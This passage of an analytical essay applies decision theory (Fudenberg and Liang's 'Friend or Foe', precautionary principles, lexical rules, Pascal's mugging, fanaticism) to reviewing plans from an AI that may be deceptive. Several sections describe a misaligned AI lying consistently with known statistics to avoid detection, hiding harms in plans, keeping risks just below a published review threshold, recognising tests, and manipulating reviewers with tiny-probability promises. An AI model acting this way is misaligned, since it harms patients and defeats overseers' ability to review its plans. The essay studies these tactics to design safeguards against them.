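Before a misaligned AI gives any advice, people can sometimes limit what it is able to do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies such limits in a medical setting, where a designer decides which patients should get a risky treatment. The designer's payoff goes up by 1 for each treated patient who needs the treatment, goes down by 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and is unchanged by untreated patients. The designer knows what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones.

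An AI could help find the patients who need treatment. The designer gives it an additional attribute of the patients, such as a pattern in their heartbeats. The designer knows how common the attribute is but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI has this information, and it reports what share of the patients with the attribute need treatment and what share of those without it do. The designer then treats any group in which the reported share is at least half.

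An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI tries to minimize the designer's payoff. To avoid detection, the misaligned AI's report must agree with the known share of patients who need treatment. For each attribute, Fudenberg and Liang calculate a best-case and a worst-case payoff. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the attribute is as useful as it could be. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the attribute is related to the need for treatment in whatever way lets the AI do the most damage.

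In one example, 2/5 of patients need treatment. If the designer does nothing further, they should treat nobody, because an average patient is more likely to lose than to gain. Suppose the designer instead discloses an attribute that 2/5 of patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment. The AI reports this, the designer treats them all, and the payoff is 2/5.

In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do. It claims instead that two-thirds of the other 60% need it, which is 40% of all patients and so agrees with what the designer already knows. The designer treats the 60%, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −3/5. Fudenberg and Liang call this pair of payoffs the trust point.

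The designer can prevent that lie by disclosing a rarer attribute, which just under 20% of patients have. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the remaining patients, who make up just over 80%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and that would be more than 40% of all patients. A misaligned AI can at most get the designer to treat the wrong fifth. This is the hedge point, where the best case is close to 1/5 and the worst is close to −1/5. At the distrust point, the designer discloses nothing and gets 0 in both cases.

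Suppose the designer puts weight $w$ on the worst case and $1-w$ on the best.

| Choice | Attribute disclosed | Worst case | Best case | Weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | One that 40% of patients have | −3/5 | 2/5 | $2/5 - w$ |
| Hedge | One that just under 20% have | −1/5 | 1/5 | $1/5 - 2w/5$ |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust is best if $w$ is below 1/3, hedging if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust if it is above 1/2. An attribute that 30% of patients have, midway in frequency between the first two, is a poor compromise. Its best case is 3/10 and its worst is −1/2, because the AI can again direct treatment to the larger group. Flipping a coin to choose between trust and hedging has the same best case on average, and a worst case of only −2/5.

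The hedge point exists only when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, a misaligned AI has less room to lie, and the designer should switch straight from trust to distrust when $w$ passes 1/2. A hospital with several groups of patients should start hedging in the group where need is furthest from an even split. If 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment, the hospital should start hedging in the first group once $w$ reaches 12.5%, but in the second only when $w$ is about 48%. Hedging in the second group, where need is almost evenly split, means disclosing almost nothing and so losing nearly all of the AI's help.

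Fudenberg and Liang suggest that $w$ can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned, with the designer maximising expected utility. On that reading, their model is another, slightly odd case of the two-level rule. Its worst and best cases also cover how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, so a designer who uses the probability of misalignment as $w$ assumes that this relationship is as favourable as possible whenever the AI is aligned and as unfavourable as possible whenever it isn't. Dworczak and Smolin avoid this by giving the agent known probabilities for everything except a misaligned adviser's behaviour.

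When Fudenberg and Liang (2026) revised *Friend or Foe*, they gave the designer more control. The designer now decides in advance how many patients in each group to treat, and the AI only chooses which ones. It can no longer trick the designer into treating 60% of patients when 40% need it. In the example, the worst case under trust improves from −3/5 to −2/5, and the hedge point is no longer useful. The designer should trust the AI if $w$ is below 1/2 and distrust it if $w$ is above 1/2. They show that this arrangement is never worse than the earlier one.

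Limiting only the number of patients treated doesn't improve the trade-off between the gain from an aligned AI and the loss from a misaligned one, since each patient an aligned AI could help is one a misaligned AI could harm. To improve it, the designer has to control what the AI can learn. Suppose the designer treats exactly 20% of patients and gives the AI only information that can't be used to pick a group in which fewer than a quarter would benefit. An aligned AI can still find 20% who all need treatment, for a payoff of 1/5. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick a group in which a quarter benefit, for a payoff of −1/10. With these limits, the AI is worth using even when $w$ is 8/15, or about 53%.

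By their formulas, a designer who knows that 2/5 of patients need treatment should leave the AI's information unrestricted while $w$ is below 0.3, restrict it more and more tightly as $w$ rises from 0.3 to 0.83, and stop using the AI after that. The restriction works in one direction. The AI may have information that identifies patients who would clearly benefit, but not information that identifies those whom the treatment would clearly harm. (Whether a hospital could find data with this property is another matter. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the supply of possible attributes is rich enough.)

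Both versions leave out much that matters to a reviewer of plans. The AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, whereas Herrmann and colleagues study partial misalignment. The designer makes one decision and never learns from the results. The designer also cannot check individual recommendations, so the model has no equivalent of a detection rate.

The cut-offs are also high because the payoffs are mild, with a wrong treatment doing only as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong treatment did 100 times as much harm, a designer who fixed the number of treatments but left the AI's information unrestricted should stop using the AI once $w$ passed 1 in 101. This threshold is close to the break-even probabilities in the worked example, where a hidden harm is 100 times as large as the benefit of a good plan.

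The reviewer can still limit the damage without having to find the harm. A planner that knows her methods can hide harm from her inspection, but it can't do more damage than its plan gives it the means to do. If a restricted first stage capped the hidden harm at 1,000, an error check that caught no hidden harms would still be the best posture for any $p$ below 7.4%, instead of only below 0.79%.

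## The precautionary principle and its critics

A reviewer who limits a plan's first stage before she has any sign of dishonesty is taking a precaution. Precautionary principles call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is. They come mainly from environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of their appeal to cases such as asbestos, where proof of a link with lung disease came too late to prevent much of the damage.

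### Three blanks to fill in

The philosopher Neil Manson observed in 2002 that the many versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each has a damage condition, which sets out the harms that matter, and a knowledge condition, which sets out how much evidence of a threat is needed. Each also has a remedy, which people should apply if a threat meets both conditions. Two people who accept the principle can define these parts so differently that they agree on very little.

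For plan review, the damage condition might cover any hidden harm of 5,000 points or more, or any irreversible harm. The knowledge condition could require only that deception be possible, or it could require proof that the planner has deceived someone. The bioethicist David Resnik proposed a standard in between. He would act on a threat that is plausible, meaning supported by arguments such as analogy or precedent, even if nobody can say how probable it is. Deception by an AI planner would meet this standard, since existing models have deceived people in simulations. The remedy might be an adversarial review, a smaller first stage or declining the plan.

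The best-known official version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. It bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein describes an even stronger version, which requires regulation whenever a risk is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high.

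Suppose that a planner has no record of deception, the reviewer puts $p$ at about 0.1%, and the plan could hide a harm of 10,000. Three versions of the principle could then lead to three different postures:

| Version | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Posture | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Deception need not be proven | Cost-effective measures | Error check | 70.4 |
| Moderate | Deception is plausible | A search for hidden harm | Adversarial review | 47.4 |
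| Strong | Deception is possible | Avoid the activity | Decline | 0 |

Because the weak version includes the words "cost-effective", the reviewer still has to compare costs and benefits. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, discusses a formulation by Aven that does not require precautions to be cost-effective. If its conditions hold, people must take precautions or give up the activity.

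Critics say that weak versions are trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection. He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that a weak version still restricts which decision rules people may use, because it excludes any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people have often used a lack of proof to argue against regulation, so the weak version does rule out something that people do. A manager who refused to pay for adversarial reviews until somebody proved that the planner was deceptive would violate the weak version.

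### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle on the grounds that regulation carries risks too. A rule that people must avoid every possible risk to health, safety or the environment would forbid both regulating and leaving things alone.

A reviewer can escape this problem in the original worked example, where declining is perfectly safe, but not in the emergency described earlier. There, any AI plan would avert a disaster that would lose 10,000, an adversarial planner's plan would do equal harm, and the human plan fails one time in ten. The table shows the chance of losing 10,000 in each case.

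| Review posture | Declining is safe, $p$ = 1% | Emergency, $p$ = 1% | Emergency, $p$ = 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Error check | 0.9% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial review | 0.4% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Decline | 0% | 10% | 10% |

When $p$ is 1%, reviewing the plan in an emergency makes a catastrophe more likely, because the reviewer sometimes rejects a good plan and falls back on the human plan. A rule against any option that might lead to catastrophe would permit declining in the first column and no option in the other two.

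Alan Randall thinks Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are usually unequal. His reply is fair if someone wants to ban a chemical that has a good substitute, but in the emergency both dangers are serious.

Steel considers several other replies and finds them inadequate. Setting a minimum level of evidence doesn't help if the dangers of the precaution also meet it. Per Sandin suggested that a precaution is always relative to a particular danger, so giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, whatever it does to antibiotic resistance. But this gives no reason to ignore resistance when deciding whether to prescribe them. A reviewer would make the same mistake if she called declining an AI's plan "cautious" because her job was to look for deception.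 Other writers rely on the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that passing a regulation is an act, so any harm it does counts as harm done. The distinction fits a reviewer a little better, since declining a plan looks like an omission. But in an emergency, officials who decline the AI's plan then carry out their own, which is also an act.

Steel's solution is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that meets this requirement. To find a usable version of the principle, he would set a safety target and then look for the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice.

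Applied to the last column of the table, a rule against any option with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe excludes all four postures, so it fails the consistency test. With a 7% limit, only adversarial review remains, and the rule can recommend it without contradiction. Steel's knowledge conditions don't have to be numerical, but with exact probabilities his procedure ends up choosing whichever option has the lowest chance of catastrophe. This answers the charge of paralysis, but the reviewer now needs some idea of how likely each danger is, which strong versions of the principle were meant to make unnecessary.

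### Peterson's conditions

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, attacks the principle more formally. He lists conditions that he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet and proves two theorems to show that the principle can't meet them.

In his simpler version of the principle, a person prefers whichever act is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and is indifferent if the chances are equal. This conflicts with a condition he calls covariance, under which making a bad outcome less likely is an improvement if everything else stays the same. Suppose two plans each have a 1% chance of a fatal outcome. The first has a 0.9% chance of killing a thousand people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million, and the second reverses those chances. A reviewer following the principle would be indifferent between them, but covariance favours the first. A defender can easily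 avoid this conflict by dropping the indifference rule and letting the number of deaths break the tie.

Peterson's second theorem is harder to avoid because it uses a weaker version of the principle. Under this version, a person should prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, their chances are not negligible, and the difference between those chances is large enough. The opposing condition is Archimedean, similar to the continuity axiom of expected utility. If an act's ordinary results get worse, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. Peterson also assumes that the person can rank all her options and respects dominance.

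Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, rejects three of Peterson's premises. He argues that Peterson treats uncertainty too narrowly, that his version of the principle is inadequate, and that the Archimedean condition assumes people can weigh fatal outcomes against ordinary ones. A defender of precaution may deny that they can. Steel similarly doubts that anyone could say, except arbitrarily, exactly how much extra chance of catastrophe would offset a given benefit.

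Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict survives much weaker assumptions. He doesn't require people to compare the likelihood of every pair of events or to rank every pair of options. He assumes only that, from any set of options, they can pick out one or more as acceptable. Nor does he need any exact offsetting. His replacement for the Archimedean condition is that there is at least one pair of options with these features:

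- Both have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely, and exactly one of those outcomes is catastrophic.
- One option is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to the catastrophe.
- The riskier option is still acceptable when the choice is between the two.

The principle makes the riskier option unacceptable in every such pair, so a single exception contradicts it. The theorem is therefore close to a plain statement of the disagreement, but it is useful because it shows how much a defender of the principle has to deny. She can't allow even one case in which a faster vaccine is worth a slightly higher chance of disaster, and few people who approve vaccines would go that far.

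Stewart suggests that the trouble may come from applying both kinds of reasoning at once. He describes a rule that applies them in turn. The person first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one probability they consider reasonable. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across those probabilities is highest.

If the reviewer thinks that $p$ is between 0.1% and 5%, the first step rules out only one option, accepting the plan unread. At the top of the range, the error check is worth about −375, adversarial review about −152 and declining 0, so the second step selects declining. If she can narrow the range to between 0.1% and 1%, the same procedure selects adversarial review, which is worth at least 10.8. In the worked example, the procedure always selects the posture with the highest expected value at the top of her range, because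 no posture gets better as $p$ rises. The first step matters more in problems where the safest option is not the best on any reasonable estimate.

### Putting catastrophe first

Some defenders of precaution take the opposite order and put avoiding catastrophe first. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule of this kind in 2021, and Steel and Bartha developed it in 2023. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out their model, which gives each option two scores. With a single possible catastrophe, the first score is

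$$EU_1(a) = -P(\text{catastrophe} \mid a),$$

and the second, $EU_2(a)$, is the expected value of ordinary costs and benefits. The person picks the option with the higher first score and uses the second only to break ties. Such a rule is called lexical, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. It satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity.

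In the original worked example, suppose a hidden harm of 10,000 counts as a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is $p$ if the reviewer accepts the plan, $0.9p$ after an error check, $0.4p$ after an adversarial review, and zero if she declines. She should therefore decline for every $p$ above zero, just as under maximin. She would treat a planner with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being adversarial the same as one that is probably adversarial, however large the benefit of a good plan. If $p$ were exactly zero, all four postures would tie on the first score, and she would run an error check.

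The lexical rule does much better than maximin in an emergency, where every option carries some chance of catastrophe. It favours accepting the plan when $p$ is below 5.6%, adversarial review when $p$ is between 5.6% and 15.9%, and declining when $p$ is higher. The thresholds for expected value are nearly the same, at 5.9% and 16.8%, because differences in the chance of losing 10,000 outweigh almost everything else in the calculation. If her range for $p$ is 0.1% to 5%, the lexical rule favours accepting, unlike maximin.

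Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule partly as a practical tool. In some urgent decisions, nobody can estimate the probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate an expected value. Treating catastrophe as beyond compensation may give better results than a calculation with invented figures, even if some benefit could compensate for it in principle. That defence is strongest where the reviewer can at least tell which option is least likely to end in catastrophe. In the original example she can tell this without any estimate of $p$, but that option is always to decline, and the rule gives no weight to what she loses by declining.

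### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson asks where catastrophe begins, and imagines a government that, early in a pandemic, counts $x$ patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that at most $x-1$ patients will need intensive care without a lockdown, and ministers are about to decide that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts $x$ patients. He is probably wrong, but there is now some chance of a catastrophe, so under the lexical rule no economic gain could justify staying open. A difference of one patient has settled the decision, although it hardly makes the outcome worse for society.

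A defender might say that $x-1$ is the number of beds, so one more patient would force doctors to choose whom to treat. Stefánsson grants that this would be tragic. But only one person would go without care, which is an average risk of 1 in $x$ for each patient, and he doesn't see how that could justify treating the two cases so differently.

The natural fix is to make the threshold vague. One extra patient would never turn an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, just as losing one hair would never make a person bald. But in a long series of policies, each adding one patient and enough money to make up for that patient, ministers should prefer each policy to the one before it. The last policy leads to a clearly catastrophic number of patients and the first clearly does not, so ministers should also prefer the first policy to the last. Their preferences are therefore circular, like those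 of the reviewer in Gustafsson's money pump who pays to end up where she started.

The defender could reply that, somewhere in the middle of the series, there is no fact about which of two neighbouring policies is better. Ministers still need to know what they may do at that point. If they may choose either policy, they can make a series of choices that leads back to where they started. If they may choose neither, they have no permissible option. If it is unclear what they may do, the same question comes up again. A lexical rule therefore has to let tiny differences decide everything, permit circular choices, or forbid every option.

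Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may be all or nothing, which removes the problem of where to draw the line. Stefánsson argues that the same trilemma then arises for probabilities. Before the particle physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson accepts that the experiment was justified, but doubts that anyone could be certain Rössler was wrong. Under the lexical rule, any remaining doubt would have been enough to cancel it, however much physicists stood to learn. Ignoring probabilities below a sharp cut-off leaves the same problem, since one more dissenting professor might push the estimate just over it, and a vague cut-off leads back to circular choices or paralysis.

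For plan review, suppose the threshold is 10,000 and $p$ is 0.1%. If a plan could hide a harm of 9,999, the reviewer may weigh it in the ordinary way and run an error check. If it could hide a harm of 10,000, she must decline it, although the extra point lowers the expected value of an error check by less than a thousandth of a point. This might be tolerable as an administrative rule, like a speed limit, and Stefánsson allows that the lexical model may work better in practice than its rivals. But an adversarial planner that knew the threshold could keep the apparent danger of its plans just below it, so convenience alone would not justify a published threshold.

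### Who has to show what

Other writers treat precaution as a rule about evidence, which sets what people should assume, or who has to prove what, before they choose an action.

In ordinary science, researchers try hard to avoid false positives, such as announcing a link between a chemical and a disease when there is none. A regulator may have more reason to fear missing a real link. Several philosophers have therefore read the precautionary principle as a preference for false alarms over missed dangers when a decision affects safety. Critics reply that people who always discount reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. A reviewer can avoid this by keeping her estimate of $p$ separate from the policy she bases on it.

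Expected value already builds in a strong preference for false alarms over missed cases. In the worked example, a reviewer moves to adversarial review when only 1 planner in 179 would be adversarial, so she accepts 178 false alarms for each real case. If she also raises her estimate of $p$ as a precaution, she counts the severity of the harm twice.

Toxicologists use a more explicit margin, usually dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people, among other uncertainties. If a reviewer likewise multiplied her estimate of $p$ by 100, she would decline any plan for which the original estimate was above about 1 in 8,000. A margin that is reasonable for setting the dose of one chemical would amount to a strong precautionary principle in plan review.

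Shifting the burden of proof can be more useful, because it changes who gathers the evidence. If a product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems. Requiring the maker to show that the product is safe gives it a reason to run tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that safety need only be proven to some standard, not with certainty, and that the two sides can share the burden. For AI plans, most of the burden should fall on the developer, which controls the training records and can test the model before release. Putting it on the planner makes little sense, since an adversarial planner could write a very persuasive case for its own honesty.

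An honest planner must also be able to meet the standard. In the earlier example where nine in ten adversarial planners recognise every test, clean runs never bring $p$ below 0.90%. If the reviewer accepts an error check alone only when $p$ is below 0.56%, even an honest planner could never qualify for this lighter review through clean runs, and the developer would have to offer another kind of evidence.

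A developer could also require very little evidence before taking precautions with its own model. For example, if it cannot rule out that a new model has reached a critical level of cyberattack ability, it could put stricter controls on internal work with the model and release only a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

In Manson's terms, the damage condition is a critical level of cyber capability, the knowledge condition is that the developer cannot rule it out, and the remedy is restrictions well short of abandoning the model. This is a fairly strong version of the principle with a moderate remedy.

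The standard in this case concerns what the model can do, though, not whether it deceives the people it works for. Testers can often settle a question about ability by giving the model hard tasks, but they can't rule out deception this way, because a careful deceiver would also produce good results. If "cannot rule out" were the knowledge condition for deception, every capable planner would meet it, and the reviewer couldn't tell one from another. She can use the standard more sensibly in the damage condition, by reviewing more heavily any plan that she can't rule out as a means of doing great harm.

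### When safety measures raise the stakes

People who argue for precaution usually assume that safety measures make things safer. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne construct an argument that such measures could make things more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would be hurt more badly, and it would be wrong to give it to her.

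Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

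If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They don't extend the argument to things like sterile surgical instruments, which don't become more dangerous because people have made them safer.

They consider three replies. One, from optimists, is that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance. Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure comes. They accept ordinary measures of this kind, but think that the same obstacles apply to a final disaster and that some mitigation would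 also delay failures until AI was more powerful.

The third kind of reply is that the first failure isn't all that matters. People might learn from it, or the benefits of AI might outweigh it. The paper is sceptical of both suggestions, but concedes that looking only at the first failure can mislead. If a terrorist is certain to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved, everyone should want to save it, even though the first attack would then be the larger one on the town.

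In the worked example, an adversarial planner hides a harm in every plan, starting at 1,000 and growing by 1,000 each time as people trust it with bigger projects. If the reviewer keeps using the planner whatever she finds, the first harm she misses averages about 1,100 with error checks and 2,500 with adversarial reviews, so better review makes the first failure worse. But if she stops using the planner as soon as she catches a deliberate harm, and the harms she misses don't alert her, the total damage averages 90,000 with error checks and about 1,100 with adversarial reviews. Her willingness to act on what she finds protects her, and the example of the climber's chalk has no counterpart to this.

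The argument also assumes that failure is certain, whereas a reviewer usually thinks her planner is probably honest. It is most worrying where a review is good enough to win people's trust but not to catch the important harms, and where nobody is prepared to stop after a warning.

In "AI survival stories", Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might prevent it. People might be unable to build such systems, or might ban them. The systems might have goals that leave humanity unharmed, or people might become good enough at controlling them. They consider a serious accident a more promising route to a ban than careful reflection.

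The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh agrees that reflection is unlikely to be enough, even if politicians adopt the precautionary principle. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds too little risk to trigger the principle, but together the decisions may add a great deal. The principle does not specify whether to judge them one at a time or all at once. She expects politicians to judge them one at a time, given how they have responded to climate change.

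But she also objects on moral grounds to waiting for an accident. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope that a disaster would win support for a ban would be using the disaster's victims as a mere means to protect others. The same objection applies to anyone who withheld safety measures so that AI would fail early, while the damage was still small.

Vredenburgh's point about scope also matters for plan review. Suppose a reviewer takes precautions only when a plan has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 300 plans from different systems each have an independent 0.1% chance, she will take no precautions, even though there is a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe. If one system writes all 300, the plans share whatever disposition it has, so she should decide how far to trust that system before she reviews its plans.

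## Very small chances of catastrophic deception

A hidden harm in the worked example costs 10,000 points, which is 100 times what a good plan is worth. Some plans could hide far more. If $L$ is the size of the hidden harm, a reviewer who maximises expected value should move from an error check to adversarial review when $p$ passes

$$\frac{28}{0.5L+15},$$

and should decline the plan when $p$ passes

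$$\frac{51.5}{0.4L+66.5}.$$

The 0.5 is the difference between the share of hidden harms that adversarial review catches (60%) and the share that the error check catches (10%). The 0.4 is the share that adversarial review misses.

| Hidden harm | Adversarial review is best above | Declining is best above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 179 | 1 in 79 |
| 1 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 7,800 |
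| 1 billion | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 7.8 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 18 billion | 1 in 7.8 billion |

For a harm of a billion, the thresholds are about 6 and 13 in 100 million. If a good plan saves one life, a harm of a billion is equivalent to ten million deaths. On that scale, the reviewer should decline a plan that could kill all eight billion people alive if the chance that the planner is adversarial is above about 1 in 6 billion.

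With harms this large, she can multiply $p$ by $L$ instead of using the formulas. An error check is enough if the product is below about 56, and she should decline if it is above about 129. She should decline whether $p$ is 0.1% or 5%, so her doubts about which is right no longer matter. Even at 0.1%, adversarial review of a plan that could hide a harm of a billion loses about 400,000 points on average.

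Maximin gives the same verdict for any $p$ above zero, and did so even when the harm was only 10,000. Expected value approaches that verdict gradually as the harm grows, and still takes account of the plan's possible gains. Suppose every payoff in the example, including those of good plans and honest mistakes, were 100,000 times larger, while the reviews cost the same. The hidden harm would again be a billion, but adversarial review would be best when $p$ is between 0.30% and 1.6%. Under expected value, a tiny probability of deception determines the choice only when the possible harm is vastly larger than the ordinary gains.

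### Pascal's mugging

Many people feel that something has gone wrong when such a small chance determines a decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the standard example in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values each happy day equally, however many he has. On average, the offer gives him 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

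Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal turns down a more ordinary deal. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with ten times the money, but a much smaller chance that he would bring 2,000 times the money. In *Counting on numbers*, his reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) takes up Pascal's point that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay.

A planner would find it harder to hide a billion points of damage in a plan than 10,000, so larger hidden harms should be less likely. If a harm ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely, the expected harm shrinks as the size of the harm grows, and the reviewer can concentrate on moderate harms. If it is more than a tenth as likely, the largest harm she can think of dominates the calculation. Nobody has the data to say which is true of AI plans.

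Other writers have continued Bostrom's story. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. He argues without appealing to magic, using plausible claims about the long-term future and the very small chance that an everyday action affects it.

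An adversarial planner could use the mugger's method on the reviewer. Suppose its plan promises a benefit of $10^{15}$ points, and she gives this a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. The promise adds 1,000 points to the expected value of accepting the plan, so accepting it unread has a higher expected value than declining it, even if $p$ is 10%. The planner she is worried about can therefore manipulate her if she lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide.

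### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is hard to avoid without making another. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and makes them only 0.1% less likely, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living another day.

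There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, every exchange in the series is worth making, so a minute chance of a vast payoff is better than a good payoff for certain. On a timid theory, some exchange is not worth making, however many extra years the devil offers for a very slightly lower chance. The third option is to give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

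Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 10,000 points looks worse than a certain loss of 1,000, a 99.8% chance of losing 100,000 looks worse still, and so on. If "worse than" is transitive, a reviewer should accept the certain loss of 1,000 to escape a chance of less than 1 in $10^{21}$ of the largest loss in the series. Expected value with no limit on utility gives the same result. Maximin is more extreme, because it requires her to accept a certain loss of 1,000 to escape any chance of losing 1,001.

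Giving up transitivity exposes her to the money pumps described earlier. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour doing so, but they think their paradox could reasonably lead someone to take that option more seriously.

### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers often call recklessness fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that any guaranteed finite value is worse than any chance above zero of a large enough finite value. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. If each life adds equally to the total, expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in $10^{100}$.

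Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but he doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

He also argues, without assuming expected value theory, that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse trouble. Suppose no payoff, however large, at a chance of 1 in a million is better than 100 points for certain. Some huge payoff at that chance may still be better than one point for certain. If so, multiplying both payoffs by 100 makes the certain option worth 100 points and leaves the chance unchanged. By the starting assumption, the gamble is then no longer better, even though the comparison has the same structure.

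Alternatively, a 1 in a million chance of a payoff, however large, is never better than a certain gain, however small. In that case, there must be two probabilities between 1 in a million and certainty, as close together as you like, where no payoff at the lower one is better than even a tiny gain at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

These are good arguments against many of the alternatives, but fanaticism has serious problems too. One comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with a chance of 1/2, 4 with a chance of 1/4, 8 with a chance of 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and whatever someone wins, they should want to exchange it for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show how to construct a gamble with this property for any reckless theory, provided the theory also accepts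 that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

Reckless theories also tend to rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are, correctly, almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could create a utopia, but they spend almost everything on looking for infinite value because they can never quite rule it out. A reviewer who thought infinite harm was barely possible would similarly choose whichever posture made it least likely, as under the lexical rule, and ignore everything else about the plan.

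### A limit on how bad a loss can be

One way to be timid is to put a bound on utility. Suppose the reviewer converts a harm of $N$ points into utility with the formula

$$u(N) = -\frac{N}{1+N/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

A harm of 10,000 counts as 9,901, so ordinary decisions hardly change. But a harm of a billion counts as only 999,001, and no harm counts as a million or more. The threshold therefore never falls below about 1 in 18,000 for adversarial review, or about 1 in 7,800 for declining. If $p$ is smaller than both, an error check is enough, however large the hidden harm could be.

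The drawback is that she barely distinguishes between catastrophes of different sizes. A harm of eight billion counts as 999,875, less than 0.1% more than a harm of one billion. She would rather face a 99.9% chance of losing eight billion than lose one billion for certain, because she gives more weight to the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing nothing than to the other seven billion. Beckstead and Thomas think such risk-seeking is especially implausible. They also doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad as they add up.

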